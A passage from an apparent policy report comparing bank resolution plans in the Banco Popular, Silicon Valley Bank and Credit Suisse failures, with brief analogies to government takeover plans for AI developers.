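The plan was still somewhat useful, because the Board started from the plan's finding about ordinary insolvency when it decided that resolution was in the public interest. But the quick sale also depended on work the bank had already done. Banco Popular had been looking for a buyer since April and had set up a virtual data room, where bidders could inspect documents online. The Board asked the bank to open this data room to potential buyers in the Board's sale. Without it, the Board would have had to assemble the same records in a few days.

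The emergency also forced the Board to work with rough figures. It had hired the accounting firm Deloitte on May 23 to value the bank and asked the bank for the necessary information the next day, but Deloitte had time to produce only a provisional valuation.

### What the courts decided

Former investors challenged the resolution in court. *The actions seeking annulment of the resolution scheme in respect of Banco* (2022), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, reports that the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, dismissed in full five of these cases, which sought to annul the Board's scheme, the Commission's endorsement of it, or both. The rulings left the sale in place even though the Board had departed from its plan.

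The Court of Justice of the European Union (2024), the higher court, set aside the part of one of the five judgments that had treated the case as admissible. Two foundations had brought that case against the Board alone. The Board's scheme takes legal effect only if the Commission endorses it, so investors have to challenge the endorsement. The ruling clarified that the Commission is legally answerable for a resolution.

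Investors are also entitled to compensation if resolution leaves them worse off than ordinary insolvency would have. In March 2020 the Single Resolution Board decided that it owed Banco Popular's former shareholders and creditors nothing, because insolvency would have cost them more. The General Court later upheld that decision, according to the Board's *SRB Statement on General Court judgment on Banco Popular decision*.

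The Board has rarely used its plans. Restoy and Walters note that national procedures, including insolvency and state support, have dealt with significantly more problem banks than the Board's resolution schemes. Later in 2017, for example, Italy used national insolvency measures and public money for Banca Popolare di Vicenza and Veneto Banca. In 2022 the Board did resolve Sberbank Europe, transferring its locally important subsidiaries to new owners while the parent went into liquidation.

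### Work that returns to the bank

The Board writes the plans, but banks do much of the preparation. In 2020 the Board published its Expectations for Banks, which describes what a bank should be able to do in a resolution. It covers governance, loss absorption, funding, continuity of operations, data, communication, and separating and restructuring the business. Banks had until the end of 2023 to develop most of these capabilities.

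Banks also write playbooks, which are operating instructions for parts of the resolution plan. If the Board's plan calls for a bail-in, for example, the bank's playbook covers how to carry it out, and the bank's systems have to produce an accurate list of the debts involved. Banks write transfer playbooks for selling all or part of the business, and they analyze which parts could be separated from the rest.

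Each bank also assesses its own resolvability. The Board introduced a standard form for this, with the first reports due by January 31, 2026, and new ones at least every two years. The form lists the same capabilities that the internal resolution team uses in its assessment. The team starts from the bank's report but also considers test results, inspections and other evidence.

The Board found reasonable agreement between the banks' ratings and its own. Apart from areas with new guidance, the typical difference was that a bank rated itself compliant while the resolution team rated it largely compliant, which suggests that banks rate themselves a little generously. However, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each team had the bank's report when it judged the bank.

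The resolution team grades each area on a five-step scale, from no material issues to an impediment that prevents part of the strategy from working. The two worst grades can lead to the formal procedure for removing impediments. In the 2025 assessment, which the Board describes as indicative, most banks received one of the two best grades in areas where the Board had not recently changed its guidance. Banks had more work left to do on data and on separating parts of a business for sale.

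The Board's plans have also become less dependent on a single strategy. In 2025 it planned to resolve 92 of the 115 banks in its remit and to let the other 23 go through liquidation. The resolution plans preferred bail-in for 78 percent of the banks they covered and a sale for the rest, but 70 banks also had a formal alternative strategy, most often a sale. The Board says its updated approach, including the greater emphasis on alternatives, draws on past crises. Such an alternative would have helped at Banco Popular, where the preferred tool was a bail-in but the authorities needed a buyer.

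### What changes with the new tests

Until recently, resolution teams relied mainly on documents that banks submitted, and used test results only in selected areas. The Single Resolution Board's *Operational guidance on resolvability testing for banks* (2025) sets out a broader program, in which each bank now has a three-year schedule of tests that the Board updates every year. Testing is to become the main way to establish whether a bank is resolvable.

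The Board expects 78 banks to carry out more than 210 tests in 2026, with over 260 planned for each of the following two years, or about three tests a year per bank. Most of the 2026 tests are dry runs, in which staff carry out a procedure as they would in a crisis. The common priorities for the year are a bail-in simulation and a test of whether a bank's information systems could keep essential services running, including after a cyberattack.

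In the 2025 tests, banks had to produce, check and submit a detailed report on their cash position daily for five consecutive business days. They also had to report how long it would take to turn various assets into usable collateral. These exercises address the kind of failure the Banco Popular plan missed. In another test, banks identified the payment systems and other market services they depend on and walked through their plans for keeping access to them.

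A bank that cannot produce a report can still describe it convincingly, but it will have trouble submitting it five days in a row. However, the banks run the tests themselves. The Board encourages but does not require them to use independent observers, though banks have said they intend to do so in most cases. The resolution team chooses what each bank tests, which limits the bank's ability to pick only exercises it expects to pass.

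The tests also focus mainly on the banks, but the authorities need practice too. In a real resolution, the Board, the ECB, the Commission and at least one national authority would all have to act within a day or two, and they may not agree on what to do even if the bank delivers perfect data on time.

### The United Kingdom

Britain adopted the EU Directive while it was a member and kept a similar division of work after it left. As the resolution authority, the Bank of England chooses the strategy for each bank and would carry it out. This is simpler than the EU's arrangement because one institution does most of what the Board, the Commission and the national authorities do in the EU.

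The Bank of England introduced its Resolvability Assessment Framework in 2019. The largest banks have to assess their own readiness for resolution, report the results to regulators and publish a summary. They must show that they would have enough financial resources, could keep operating and restructure afterwards, and could coordinate with the authorities and communicate with customers and markets. The Bank of England then publishes its own assessment of each bank.

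The first assessment, in June 2022, covered eight major banks. The Bank of England concluded that if one of them failed, it could stay open and keep providing vital services while its shareholders and investors bore the losses. The Bank also found shortcomings at three and smaller points for improvement at six. It reported further progress in its second assessment, in August 2024.

Naming the banks puts some pressure on their managers. The Single Resolution Board's annual report gives the number of banks with a particular weakness but doesn't name them, so a bank with poor results is less likely to face questions from investors. However, a bank that writes a public summary for investors has a reason to make its preparations sound complete.

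### Objections and replies

Critics of the European system can object that it produces plans slowly. Restoy and Walters describe a 12-month cycle in which the resolution team drafts the plan, the Board reviews it and consults the ECB, the Board approves it, and the bank and national authorities learn the results. If a group also operates in EU countries outside the banking union, the authorities have up to four months to reach a joint decision. If they fail, an authority that disagrees can write its own plan for the part of the group in its country, so two authorities could enter a crisis with different plans for the same group.

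Restoy and Walters attribute most of this complexity to the EU's institutions and the coexistence of EU and national laws. The British system, where an authority also writes the plan but fewer institutions take part, suggests they are right. The European system is not slow by American standards. The Board must review its plans at least once a year, while the largest American banks file a full plan only every four years. The bigger concern is that even an annual plan can become outdated within months.

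The European Banking Authority's *Final Report Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on the content of resolution plans* (2026) proposes removing duplication from EU resolution plans, making more use of alternative strategies, and simplifying cooperation among authorities. A shorter plan would be easier to update, and officials would be more likely to read it before they needed it.

The authority's dependence on information from the bank is harder to fix. The Board has broad legal powers to demand data, but it found that requesting information as needed did not work well under stress. It now wants banks to keep a permanent, regularly updated collection of the data needed to value them in a resolution. Deloitte had to value Banco Popular in a hurry in 2017, and banks have until 2030 to meet the Board's expectations on valuation.

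The authority can also get information from supervisors, who must share what they already know about the bank, and from inspections, which resolution teams can use to check the bank's claims. These sources are most useful when officials know what to look for. A dry run is more likely to reveal a forgotten contract clause, because staff have to use the systems and contracts that a real resolution would depend on.

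Another objection is that managers will take little interest in a plan that somebody else wrote and they can see only in summary. Playbooks, self-assessments and tests partly address this. The Board also expects a bank's directors and senior managers to be actively involved in the preparations. Employees who have practiced a bail-in or prepared the data for a sale have a stake in those parts of the plan, even if they did not choose the strategy.

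Managers may have little enthusiasm for the strategy, because the Regulation calls for the authorities to replace a failed bank's senior managers, except any they need to keep. It also requires the managers to give all necessary assistance. Asking managers to keep accurate records and practice specific tasks seems more realistic than having them write the plan.

The latest EU reform keeps this division of work. Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a legal news site, reports that the EU published the new rules on April 20, 2026, and that most of the changes to the Regulation apply from May 11, 2028. The Single Resolution Board says the rules provide more options for dealing with small and medium-sized banks. Restoy and Walters expect deposit insurance money to count toward part of the 8 percent that these banks' investors must otherwise absorb before the Single Resolution Fund can help. The authorities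 could then plan to sell some banks that have too little debt for a bail-in, and would need to prepare those banks for sale well before a crisis.

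## Silicon Valley Bank, 2023: a bank's own plan left unused

Unlike Banco Popular, which failed with a plan written by a public authority, Silicon Valley Bank had written its own. The California bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, filed the plan with the FDIC on December 1, 2022, and failed 99 days later, before the FDIC had finished reviewing it.

### The FDIC's rule for insured banks

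The bank filed its plan under a rule that the FDIC adopted in 2012. Unlike a section 165(d) plan, which covers a whole banking group and centers on bankruptcy, a plan under this rule covers only the insured bank, which the FDIC would resolve as receiver. According to the FDIC, the plan must offer a way to give depositors timely access to their insured money, get the most for the bank's assets and keep creditors' losses low.

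The bank therefore writes the plan, and the FDIC carries it out. This makes the rule a closer precedent than section 165(d) for a takeover plan written by an AI developer, because under section 165(d) the company's own managers would carry out much of the plan.

The FDIC's 2012 rule required resolution plans from banks with at least $50 billion in assets. It was the only rule that required a plan from Silicon Valley Bank's group, because Congress raised the threshold for section 165(d) plans in 2018 and the bank's parent company was too small to meet it.

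For more than two years, the FDIC did not enforce even that requirement. It suspended filings in November 2018 while it reconsidered the rule, and in January 2021 it resumed them only for banks with at least $100 billion in assets. The FDIC Office of Inspector General's *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks* (2024) estimates that without the pause, Silicon Valley Bank would probably have filed its first plan in 2019, and Signature Bank, a New York bank that failed two days after it, in 2021. The FDIC would have had time to criticize both plans, and the banks would have had time to improve them.

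An FDIC staff memo (2023) records that 21 banks filed resolution plans on December 1, 2022. Silicon Valley Bank's plan was its first. First Republic, another California bank, had last filed in 2018, when it was much smaller. Signature had until June 2023 to file and never did.

### What the plan left out

An appendix to GAO's *Preliminary Review of Agency Actions Related to March 2023 Bank Failures* (2023) contains the fullest public assessment of Silicon Valley Bank's plan. FDIC officials told GAO that, on a preliminary reading, the plan was not thorough. It did not name potential buyers for the whole bank, for particular portfolios or for businesses the FDIC could sell separately. It also lacked detail on how the bank would communicate in a crisis, how much cash it would need and where the cash would come from.

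These omissions were serious for this bank. Its assets had grown by 198 percent between 2019 and 2021, compared with a median of 33 percent at 19 similar banks. It had funded much of that growth with deposits above the $250,000 insurance limit, whose owners have the most reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble. If the bank failed, the FDIC would need cash and a buyer quickly, and the plan offered little help with either.

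The officials gave this assessment after the bank had failed, when they had some reason to blame the plan. But it is easy to check whether the plan lacked a list of buyers, and the FDIC's large-bank division told the Inspector General much the same thing. One official there said the plan's poor quality had made it harder to understand how the bank was organized and connected to its parent company.

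According to GAO's appendix, FDIC staff were still reviewing the plan when the bank closed. They told GAO that a review usually takes five to six months, after which they would have presented it to the FDIC's board and sent the bank formal feedback. The Inspector General puts the initial review at about four months. By either estimate, the bank failed before the review would have been finished. For Signature, the FDIC had held only a preparatory meeting, in April 2022.

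### From the run to the sale

On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost about $1.8 billion selling securities and wanted to raise new capital. The next day customers withdrew more than $40 billion of its roughly $175 billion in deposits. That day the FDIC's resolution staff learned that the bank might fail.

California's bank regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank at 11:15 a.m. on Friday, March 10, and appointed the FDIC as receiver. The FDIC moved the insured deposits to a bank it had created for the purpose and told uninsured depositors that they might receive part of their money as soon as Monday. The same day, it drew up a list of 24 potential bidders, a kind of list the failed bank's own plan lacked.

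The FDIC began the sale at 8:15 on Saturday evening and asked for bids by 2:30 on Sunday afternoon. Bidders had less than a day to examine a bank with $209 billion in assets. Their offers covered only the insured deposits.

The government changed the terms while the FDIC was evaluating these offers. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve had concluded that losses for uninsured depositors would probably cause runs at other banks. Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, sent the Treasury Secretary the board's unanimous recommendation to use the systemic risk exception, which frees the FDIC from having to choose the cheapest option (Gruenberg, 2023). The Secretary approved it for both banks shortly before 6 p.m. on Sunday.

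The FDIC could now guarantee every deposit. It moved all of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits and nearly all its assets into a bridge bank, which opened on Monday. It also invited new bids, which could include the uninsured deposits. On March 26, First Citizens Bank agreed to buy the bridge bank's deposits and loans.

By March 28, the FDIC had estimated that Silicon Valley Bank's failure would cost its insurance fund $20 billion and Signature's $2.5 billion. It attributed about $19.2 billion of the combined total to covering uninsured deposits, and the law requires it to recover that amount through a special charge on banks. The FDIC warned that these early estimates could change.

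### The FDIC's own readiness

The Inspector General concluded that the FDIC's readiness for failures like these was "not sufficiently mature" to make its response consistently efficient. The report describes staff shortages, unfinished guidance and too little practice.

At the end of February 2023, 28 of the 97 positions in the FDIC branch responsible for planning and leading large resolutions were vacant. Draft estimates from 2022 showed a shortage of 66 people for handling a large failure, mostly in communications and in keeping the failed bank's operations running. An internal analysis had also found 15 significant technology gaps. For example, the FDIC's methods for securing a failed bank's computer systems would not work at the scale of a large bank.

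The FDIC had drafted a framework for resolving large regional banks, with a guide for each part of the process. Most of the guides dated from August 2022, and they still contained 35 high-priority gaps. One guide lacked the practical steps for giving bidders access to a bank's records. Another had no method for estimating the value of a bridge bank, an estimate the FDIC normally needs to compare the costs of its options.

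In the framework's sample timeline, closer monitoring starts about 270 days before a failure and final preparations about 90 days before. The FDIC put Silicon Valley Bank on its watch list 323 days before the bank failed, but the closer monitoring never started and the final preparations lasted one day. In November 2022, a senior FDIC official had warned an advisory committee that a large regional bank would probably fail by running out of cash, and that the failure would be fast. A takeover plan for an AI developer might have to work on equally short notice if the emergency were a dangerous model.

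Two FDIC divisions shared the work, one that planned for large banks and another with long experience closing and selling smaller ones. They had written memos dividing the responsibilities but had not recently tested them in a joint exercise. The large-bank division had proposed a full simulation of a bridge bank by December 2022, but the FDIC had not held it when the banks failed. During the failures, staff in the other division were generally unfamiliar with the new framework and used their procedures for other banks. The two divisions sometimes duplicated each other's work and sent the failed banks' employees overlapping requests for data.

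The large-bank division held some exercises of its own, including one about Signature in November 2022. Staff discussed three questions and concluded that the FDIC would probably have to liquidate the bank, because so many of its deposits were uninsured. This forecast was inaccurate, even though the authority had done the planning itself. Four months later the FDIC put Signature into a bridge bank and sold most of it, which was possible partly because the government had guaranteed the uninsured deposits.

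Some of the FDIC's preparations worked well. It had already drafted the documents for setting up a bridge bank and had an established way of recruiting executives, so both bridge banks opened quickly with new chief executives. It also offered retention packages to thousands of employees, which helped keep the bridge banks running. The FDIC did all of this work itself, and most of it would have been useful at any large bank.

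### A poor plan, an unread plan or an unready authority

The bank's plan may have been useless because it was poor, because the people who needed it had not read it, or because the FDIC could not have carried out any plan. Comparing the three large banks that failed that spring gives limited evidence about which explanation is right. The facts in the table come from GAO and the Inspector General.

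| | Silicon Valley Bank | Signature | First Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets at failure | $209 billion | $110 billion | $229 billion |
| Bank's own plan | First version, December 2022 | None | Third version, December 2022 |
| FDIC review | Unfinished | Nothing to review | Unfinished |
| Final preparations | 1 day | 2 days | 4 days |
| Closed | March 10 | March 12 | May 1 |
| Sold | March 26 | March 20 | May 1 |
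| Systemic risk exception | Yes | Yes | No |

Signature had no plan, yet the FDIC sold most of it in eight days, half the time it took to sell Silicon Valley Bank. This suggests that Silicon Valley Bank's plan gave the FDIC little practical advantage. The comparison does not show that plans are worthless, because Signature was only about half the size.

The plan's poor quality cannot fully explain this, because even a good plan would have reached the right people too late. The division that would help close and sell the bank got access to the plan on March 9, the day before the failure. Ten of its employees had been helping to review other banks' plans, but the large-bank division had shared only seven of the 21 plans with them, and Silicon Valley Bank's was not one of the seven. They also had not seen the FDIC's own plan for resolving the bank, which the large-bank division had not had time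 to update with the contents of the bank's plan.

First Republic's resolution went better. The bank's plan had been through earlier rounds of FDIC review, and both divisions had access to the new version. The FDIC also monitored the bank closely for about seven weeks after the March failures and prepared its own resolution plan during that time. California's bank regulator closed First Republic on May 1, and the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan Chase the same day, without using the systemic risk exception. This suggests a bank's plan can help when officials know it and have time to adapt it, though the extra weeks may have mattered more than the plan itself.

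The FDIC could have acted on a plan, since it opened two bridge banks within days and found buyers for both. But the unfinished guidance and lack of joint practice made its response slower and more confused, and would also have made a better plan less useful.

Even a well-written plan that everyone had read might not have avoided most of the cost. The government guaranteed the uninsured deposits because it feared runs at other banks, and a plan for a single bank can do little about that. A better plan might have helped by making a quick sale possible. If bidders could have examined good records on Friday, one might have offered to take all the deposits before the government had to guarantee them. To provide those records, the FDIC would have needed working access to the bank's data more than a written strategy.

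### The 2024 rule

The FDIC approved a revised resolution-plan rule in June 2024. *Resolution Plans Required for Insured Depository Institutions With $100 Billion or More* kept the full-plan requirement for banks of that size and required shorter informational filings from banks with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets.

The new rule required each of the larger banks to describe how the FDIC could resolve it, from the day it failed until the FDIC's work was finished, normally by using a bridge bank. Each bank also had to provide a failure scenario and an analysis of what it would be worth. The FDIC could find a plan not credible, and it could take enforcement action if a bank broke the rule. It would also periodically test the capabilities the rule required, such as the ability to quickly fill a virtual data room for bidders.

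Hill (2024), in *Statement by Vice Chairman Travis Hill on the Final Rule*, opposed the new version. Hill agreed that the 2023 failures showed the importance of setting up a data room quickly, but thought the rule went far beyond the lessons of those failures. The argument for keeping the strategy section is that drafting it can lead a bank to find its own problems, such as a payroll it cannot run without its parent, but the FDIC would have to check the strategy against the facts anyway.

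### From strategy to data

Hill became acting chairman in January 2025 and began to change the requirements that April. The FDIC waived the failure scenario and the requirement to base the strategy on a bridge bank, but didn't change the text of the rule. Orrick's *FDIC’s Hill highlights lessons from large bank failures and resolution planning reforms* (2025) reports a speech that October in which Hill explained his reasoning. He said the 2023 failures had shown how costly and difficult it was to rely on a bridge bank, and that a sale over the weekend was generally the best outcome.

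The Silicon Valley Bank case supports this only in part. Selling the bank over the first weekend would have been better, and the FDIC tried, but it had no acceptable buyer by Monday and so needed the bridge bank. Someone should write the fallback strategy, though it may not need to be the bank.

At the end of 2025, the FDIC announced that its 2026 tests would focus on data rooms. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses FDIC Update on Resolution Planning for Large Banks* (2026) notes that banks would get about 30 days' notice. That seems generous, given that the FDIC had one day to prepare for Silicon Valley Bank's failure. A test with long notice can show that a bank can assemble its records, but it is weaker evidence that the bank could do so overnight.

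In June 2026 the FDIC proposed to make the change in direction permanent. According to Cleary Gottlieb, banks would no longer have to submit a strategy, a failure scenario or a valuation analysis. The threshold for filing would rise to $100 billion, releasing 16 of the 48 banks now covered. The FDIC would check whether a filing met the requirements and ask questions about it, but no longer judge whether it was credible. It would also remove the specific provision on enforcement.

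Banks would have to provide more operational facts. They would map their computer systems and report when each day they finish processing deposits and loans, so that the FDIC knows when it can stop or redirect money. They would identify key employees who also work for another company in the group, since those people may be harder to keep. They would also describe how they depend on their affiliates, but would no longer have to analyze the obstacles to separating from them.

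The FDIC's proposal would drop some of the requirements that Silicon Valley Bank had met badly. The bank's plan did not identify buyers for parts of the bank or explain how it would communicate in a crisis. Under the proposal, a bank would no longer have to analyze which parts the FDIC could sell separately or meet most of the communications requirements.

This may be reasonable if the FDIC does the missing analysis itself. Gould, who voted for the proposal, said in the OCC's *Comptroller Issues Statement at FDIC Board Meeting* (2026) that the FDIC should not try to "outsource its resolution responsibilities to banks". He wants the FDIC to spend its resources rebuilding its ability to carry out resolutions. That would address many of the Inspector General's findings, although the banks would still have better information than the FDIC.

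The proposal would also end the capability tests under the insured-bank rule. In their place, the FDIC has proposed a discount on deposit insurance fees for large banks that can fill a data room within a set time or give the FDIC prescribed access to their data. Rewarding banks for having a working capability is better than having them pay consultants to describe one. But participation would be voluntary, and a badly run bank might not take part. GAO found that Silicon Valley Bank and Signature had been slow to fix problems that regulators had already pointed out.

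If the FDIC adopts these proposals, it will mainly ask banks for data, give them an incentive to be able to deliver it quickly, and take on more of the work itself. In November 2026 it proposed to repeal another rule, which requires banks with at least two million deposit accounts to maintain systems that can determine within 24 hours which deposits are insured. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) calls this a bet that the FDIC's own systems have caught up. As recently as March 2024, the FDIC's internal list of risks included the possibility that those systems would be unable to handle the data from a large, complex bank.

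The FDIC has excused every covered bank from filing in 2027 while it finishes the rule it proposed in June. Many banks have recent plans on file, so this pause is less risky than the one that began in 2018. But a bank that grows past the threshold before the new rule takes effect could fail without ever having filed a plan, as Signature did.

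## Credit Suisse, 2023: an authority's plan left unused

Nine days after Silicon Valley Bank closed, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse, the country's other global bank. The Swiss Financial Market Supervisory Authority (FINMA) had written its own plan for resolving Credit Suisse but did not use it.

### Three plans and two authors

Swiss law requires three plans for a bank like Credit Suisse. Under the *Ordinance on Banks and Savings Banks*, the bank writes a recovery plan, which FINMA approves. It also writes an emergency plan, which must show how the functions that matter most to Switzerland, such as domestic deposits, loans and payments, would continue if the bank were about to become insolvent. FINMA reviews whether the emergency plan would work. FINMA itself writes the resolution plan for the whole group, using data that the bank must supply.

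Only FINMA can start restructuring or bankruptcy proceedings against a bank, according to its *Legal basis for the recovery and resolution of banks*. It was therefore responsible for writing, approving and carrying out the global plan.

FINMA's preferred strategy was a single-point-of-entry bail-in, applied only to the holding company at the top of the group. *Deep Dive* (2025), by the Swiss law firm Homburger, describes the emergency plan as the fallback. If the bail-in failed, the Swiss subsidiary would keep operating on its own, and the parent bank, which owned the subsidiaries and managed the group's cash, would probably go bankrupt.

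FINMA had more power to enforce the bank's emergency plan than to remove obstacles to its own global plan. If the emergency plan was inadequate, FINMA could order the bank to move its Swiss functions into a separate company. If FINMA found an obstacle to the global plan, it could only require the bank to hold more loss-absorbing debt or cash, a power it gained in January 2023. Until then it had rewarded progress with discounts on the bank's capital requirements, and Credit Suisse had already earned the maximum discount. The Single Resolution Board, by contrast, can order a bank to reorganize when its structure obstructs the Board's plan.

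### A green rating

FINMA publishes its view of these preparations every year. In March 2022, it announced that it had again approved Credit Suisse's recovery plan, still considered the bank's emergency plan effective, and saw further progress on the group's resolvability (FINMA, 2022). But it found that the emergency plans of three domestic banks were not ready.

FINMA (2023) published its next assessment in April 2023, five weeks after the takeover, but it described the position at the end of 2022. Al Arabiya reported in *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn Swiss watchdog says* (2023) that Credit Suisse scored green in every category. In *Focus on the large global Swiss banks*, FINMA wrote that it had again tested whether the two large banks could deliver the data for a bail-in within 12 hours, and that an external assessment had confirmed that a bail-in was feasible in the American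 capital market.

FINMA explained that a green rating meant a plan essentially met the legal requirements and appeared to be a viable option, but that whether anyone would use it depended on the crisis. That caution is fair, but FINMA was also grading the preparations for its own plan, which gave it some reason to be lenient.

The Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) records that FINMA began privately pressing Credit Suisse in July 2022 to improve its contingency plan. In early 2023, FINMA urged the bank to broaden the measures in its plans. On March 15, 2023, with the bank close to failure, FINMA gave it until the next day to finalize its recovery plan.

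### Five months of preparation

Credit Suisse lost a net CHF 32.3 billion from 2012 to 2022. In early October 2022, a journalist's tweet about the collapse of a global bank set off speculation about Credit Suisse, and clients began to leave. On some days they withdrew CHF 12 billion or more. By December 22, they had withdrawn about CHF 130 billion in deposits.

FINMA started drafting its restructuring order in mid-October. In November it practiced valuing the bank for a bail-in, using live data and working with the bank and American and British authorities. According to the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), FINMA eventually cut the time it would need to carry out a resolution to five days, down from between seven and ten. By contrast, the FDIC had one day to make its final preparations for Silicon Valley Bank.

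The authorities were also exploring a sale. In October the chairman of the Swiss National Bank, the central bank, informally asked the chairman of UBS about a takeover. On December 29, FINMA told Credit Suisse to draw up a shortlist of buyers, set up a virtual data room and prepare for a rapid takeover by UBS. The bank named four possible buyers in early January and reported the data room ready by mid-month.

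These were preparations for a private sale. The authorities had not planned to sell the whole bank through resolution, because they considered the bank too large and complex. FINMA's resolution plan therefore did not include a sale to UBS in which Credit Suisse's investors took losses in the usual order.

### The weekend of March 18 and 19

On March 15 the chairman of Saudi National Bank, a large shareholder, ruled out investing more in Credit Suisse. Withdrawals accelerated, and that evening Credit Suisse asked the central bank for emergency loans. The authorities wanted a solution by Sunday night, before Asian markets opened.

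UBS gave the authorities a one-page list of conditions, which included a government guarantee against losses, loans without collateral and long-term relief from capital rules. The authorities replied that they could meet some conditions only in part and others not at all. Having an alternative ready should have strengthened the authorities' position, although UBS still won large concessions.

The authorities had considered a merger, a resolution and nationalization. They rejected nationalization early because they judged it worse for taxpayers and less likely to calm markets. FINMA's foreign counterparts received near-final resolution documents on Saturday, and UBS and Credit Suisse agreed to merge on Sunday. The table uses the Financial Stability Board's account to compare the merger with the resolution FINMA had ready.

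| | Merger with UBS | FINMA's resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Credit Suisse shareholders | Received CHF 3 billion in UBS shares | Would have lost everything |
| Riskiest bonds, about CHF 16 billion | Written off | Would have been written off |
| Other bail-in bonds | Left intact | Would have become new shares |
| New central bank facilities | Two of up to CHF 100 billion each, one with a government guarantee | One of CHF 100 billion, with a government guarantee |
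| Government cover for losses | Up to CHF 9 billion, after UBS had borne the first CHF 5 billion | Not part of the package |
| Management | UBS | New managers for an independent bank |

The government used an emergency decree to stop the shareholders of both banks from voting on the merger. FINMA ordered the riskiest bonds written off because their terms required it once the bank received public support. This alarmed investors elsewhere, because shareholders normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything. The Bank of England, the Single Resolution Board and Hong Kong's monetary authority issued statements to reassure investors in similar bonds.

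UBS gave up the loss guarantee in August 2023, and by then Credit Suisse had repaid the government-backed loans. Taxpayers had carried the risk for nearly five months.

### Why the authorities preferred a merger

The Swiss authorities feared that imposing losses on bondholders, days after the American bank failures, would spread the panic. They also worried about the mechanics of a bail-in and doubted that customers would trust an independent Credit Suisse even after one. A merger offered certainty by Monday morning. FINMA also regards resolution as a last resort, to be used only when nothing else would stabilize the bank equally well. Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, did not want Switzerland to experiment by being the first country to close a global bank, according to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023).

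The doubt about customers seems the best of these reasons. The bail-in would have raised Credit Suisse's core capital to about 44 percent of its risk-weighted assets, compared with the legal threshold of 5 percent for FINMA to intervene over a lack of capital. But the bank had met its capital requirements while its customers were leaving, so even a very large increase in capital might not have brought them back. Banco Popular's plan had also relied on rebuilding capital at a bank that ran out of cash, though FINMA's package at least included central bank loans.

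The bank's own emergency plan was no more attractive. Homburger notes that customers were also pulling money out of the supposedly protected Swiss subsidiary. Using the emergency plan would probably have bankrupted the parent bank, which was so large that its failure alone could endanger the Swiss financial system. FINMA's global plan had no specific strategy for the parent bank if the bail-in did not solve its problems.

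### Too scared to use it?

Zhang takes this case as evidence that regulators will not use an untested resolution tool during a panic. Resolution deals with one firm at a time, Zhang argues, so it suits a firm whose troubles are its own but cannot calm a panic about the whole system. When bad news first spreads, officials cannot tell which kind of trouble they face. If they try something new and it fails, they may cause a recession, and wealthy, well-connected people are demanding a rescue. Bailouts have worked before, so officials choose one. Investors then expect another next time, which makes resolution less credible.

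The premise about telling the two kinds of trouble apart fits Credit Suisse poorly. Zhang accepts that the bank's problems were its own, and the authorities had been watching them for months. Large investors whom the Financial Stability Board interviewed in July 2023 had also seen the failure as isolated and had expected a resolution in which bondholders took losses.

Swiss officials could not predict the effects of their own plan. The central bank and the finance ministry stressed the danger that a bail-in could set off a financial crisis. Most of the foreign authorities and private institutions that a Swiss expert group consulted thought the danger was considerably smaller, though they were speaking after the panic had passed. Better preparation could have narrowed this disagreement. A working group began studying the economic consequences of each option in January 2023, but the crisis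 came in March, before it had finished.

Keller-Sutter's refusal to experiment supports the premise about untested tools. Officials probably worried about blame as well as economic cost, since those who ordered the first bail-in of a global bank would have had to answer for the consequences. But the merger was also an unfamiliar procedure, even if its result, a strong bank backing a weak one, was familiar. It required emergency laws, the suspension of shareholders' votes, central bank loans without the usual collateral, and a loss for some bondholders while shareholders were paid.

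There is less evidence of lobbying, since Zhang's examples are American investors who publicly demanded a rescue of Silicon Valley Bank. In the Swiss case, the main foreign authorities had confirmed they were ready to support a resolution. Swiss officials had also been exploring a UBS takeover since October, so they were not simply improvising. They had prepared two courses of action and chose the one that looked safer.

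### Practicing on smaller firms

Zhang proposes using the resolution tools on smaller firms first. Congress would lower the Dodd–Frank threshold from $250 billion in assets to perhaps $25 billion, which would cover at least 85 bank holding companies. Regulators could then gain experience on failures large enough to matter but unlikely to bring down the financial system. They would learn little from a much lower threshold, because 373 banks with less than $10 billion in assets have failed since 2010 without special treatment, and nobody doubts that the FDIC can handle them.

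Zhang compares this with the Federal Reserve's emergency lending programs. In the 2007–2008 crisis, the Fed had to design many of them from scratch and took nine months to set up six. In 2020 it launched thirteen in two months.

The comparison suggests that practice helps, but successfully resolving a $30 billion bank might not persuade a finance minister to try it on a global one. Zhang also considers Congress unlikely to act and excludes Switzerland from the proposal, because UBS is now the country's only large bank. Frontier AI developers are also few, so a government would have to learn mostly from exercises.

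### The Financial Stability Board's reply

The Financial Stability Board's review concluded that years of planning had given the Swiss authorities "an executable alternative" to the merger, and the Board rejected the view that the case had shown resolution to be unworkable. FINMA had the valuations, the draft order and enough debt to convert, and it told the Board that it would have gone ahead with resolution on March 19 if the banks had not agreed to merge.

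Some of this work also helped the merger. Officials had drafted a law for a public liquidity backstop, which lets the central bank lend to a failing bank with a government guarantee. They had intended it for resolution, but were able to quickly turn it into an emergency decree to support the merger.

The Board had reasons to be generous, because it was reviewing its own standard in consultation with the authorities that had handled the crisis. Its review also describes a legal problem that suggests "executable" was a little too strong. American investors held a significant share of Credit Suisse's bail-in debt, and American law treats the conversion of bonds into shares as a sale of securities. The bank would have needed to register the sale or qualify for an exemption. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets, does not confirm exemptions in advance,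 so the bank had to rely on its lawyers' advice. The Commission's staff were less confident than the external assessors FINMA had cited, and thought the necessary disclosures would be hard to compile over a weekend.

This was still unresolved in October 2025. The FDIC speech *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* (2025) warned that such uncertainty could call an entire single-point-of-entry resolution into question. The Financial Stability Board was setting up a task force on the issue, chaired by the FDIC.

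FINMA could probably have started the resolution, but nobody knows whether it would have worked. The Board's evidence is mostly about whether officials could act, and Zhang's argument is about whether they would. Officials can leave a plan unused even when they could carry it out, if a less frightening option is available.

### What the parliamentary inquiry added

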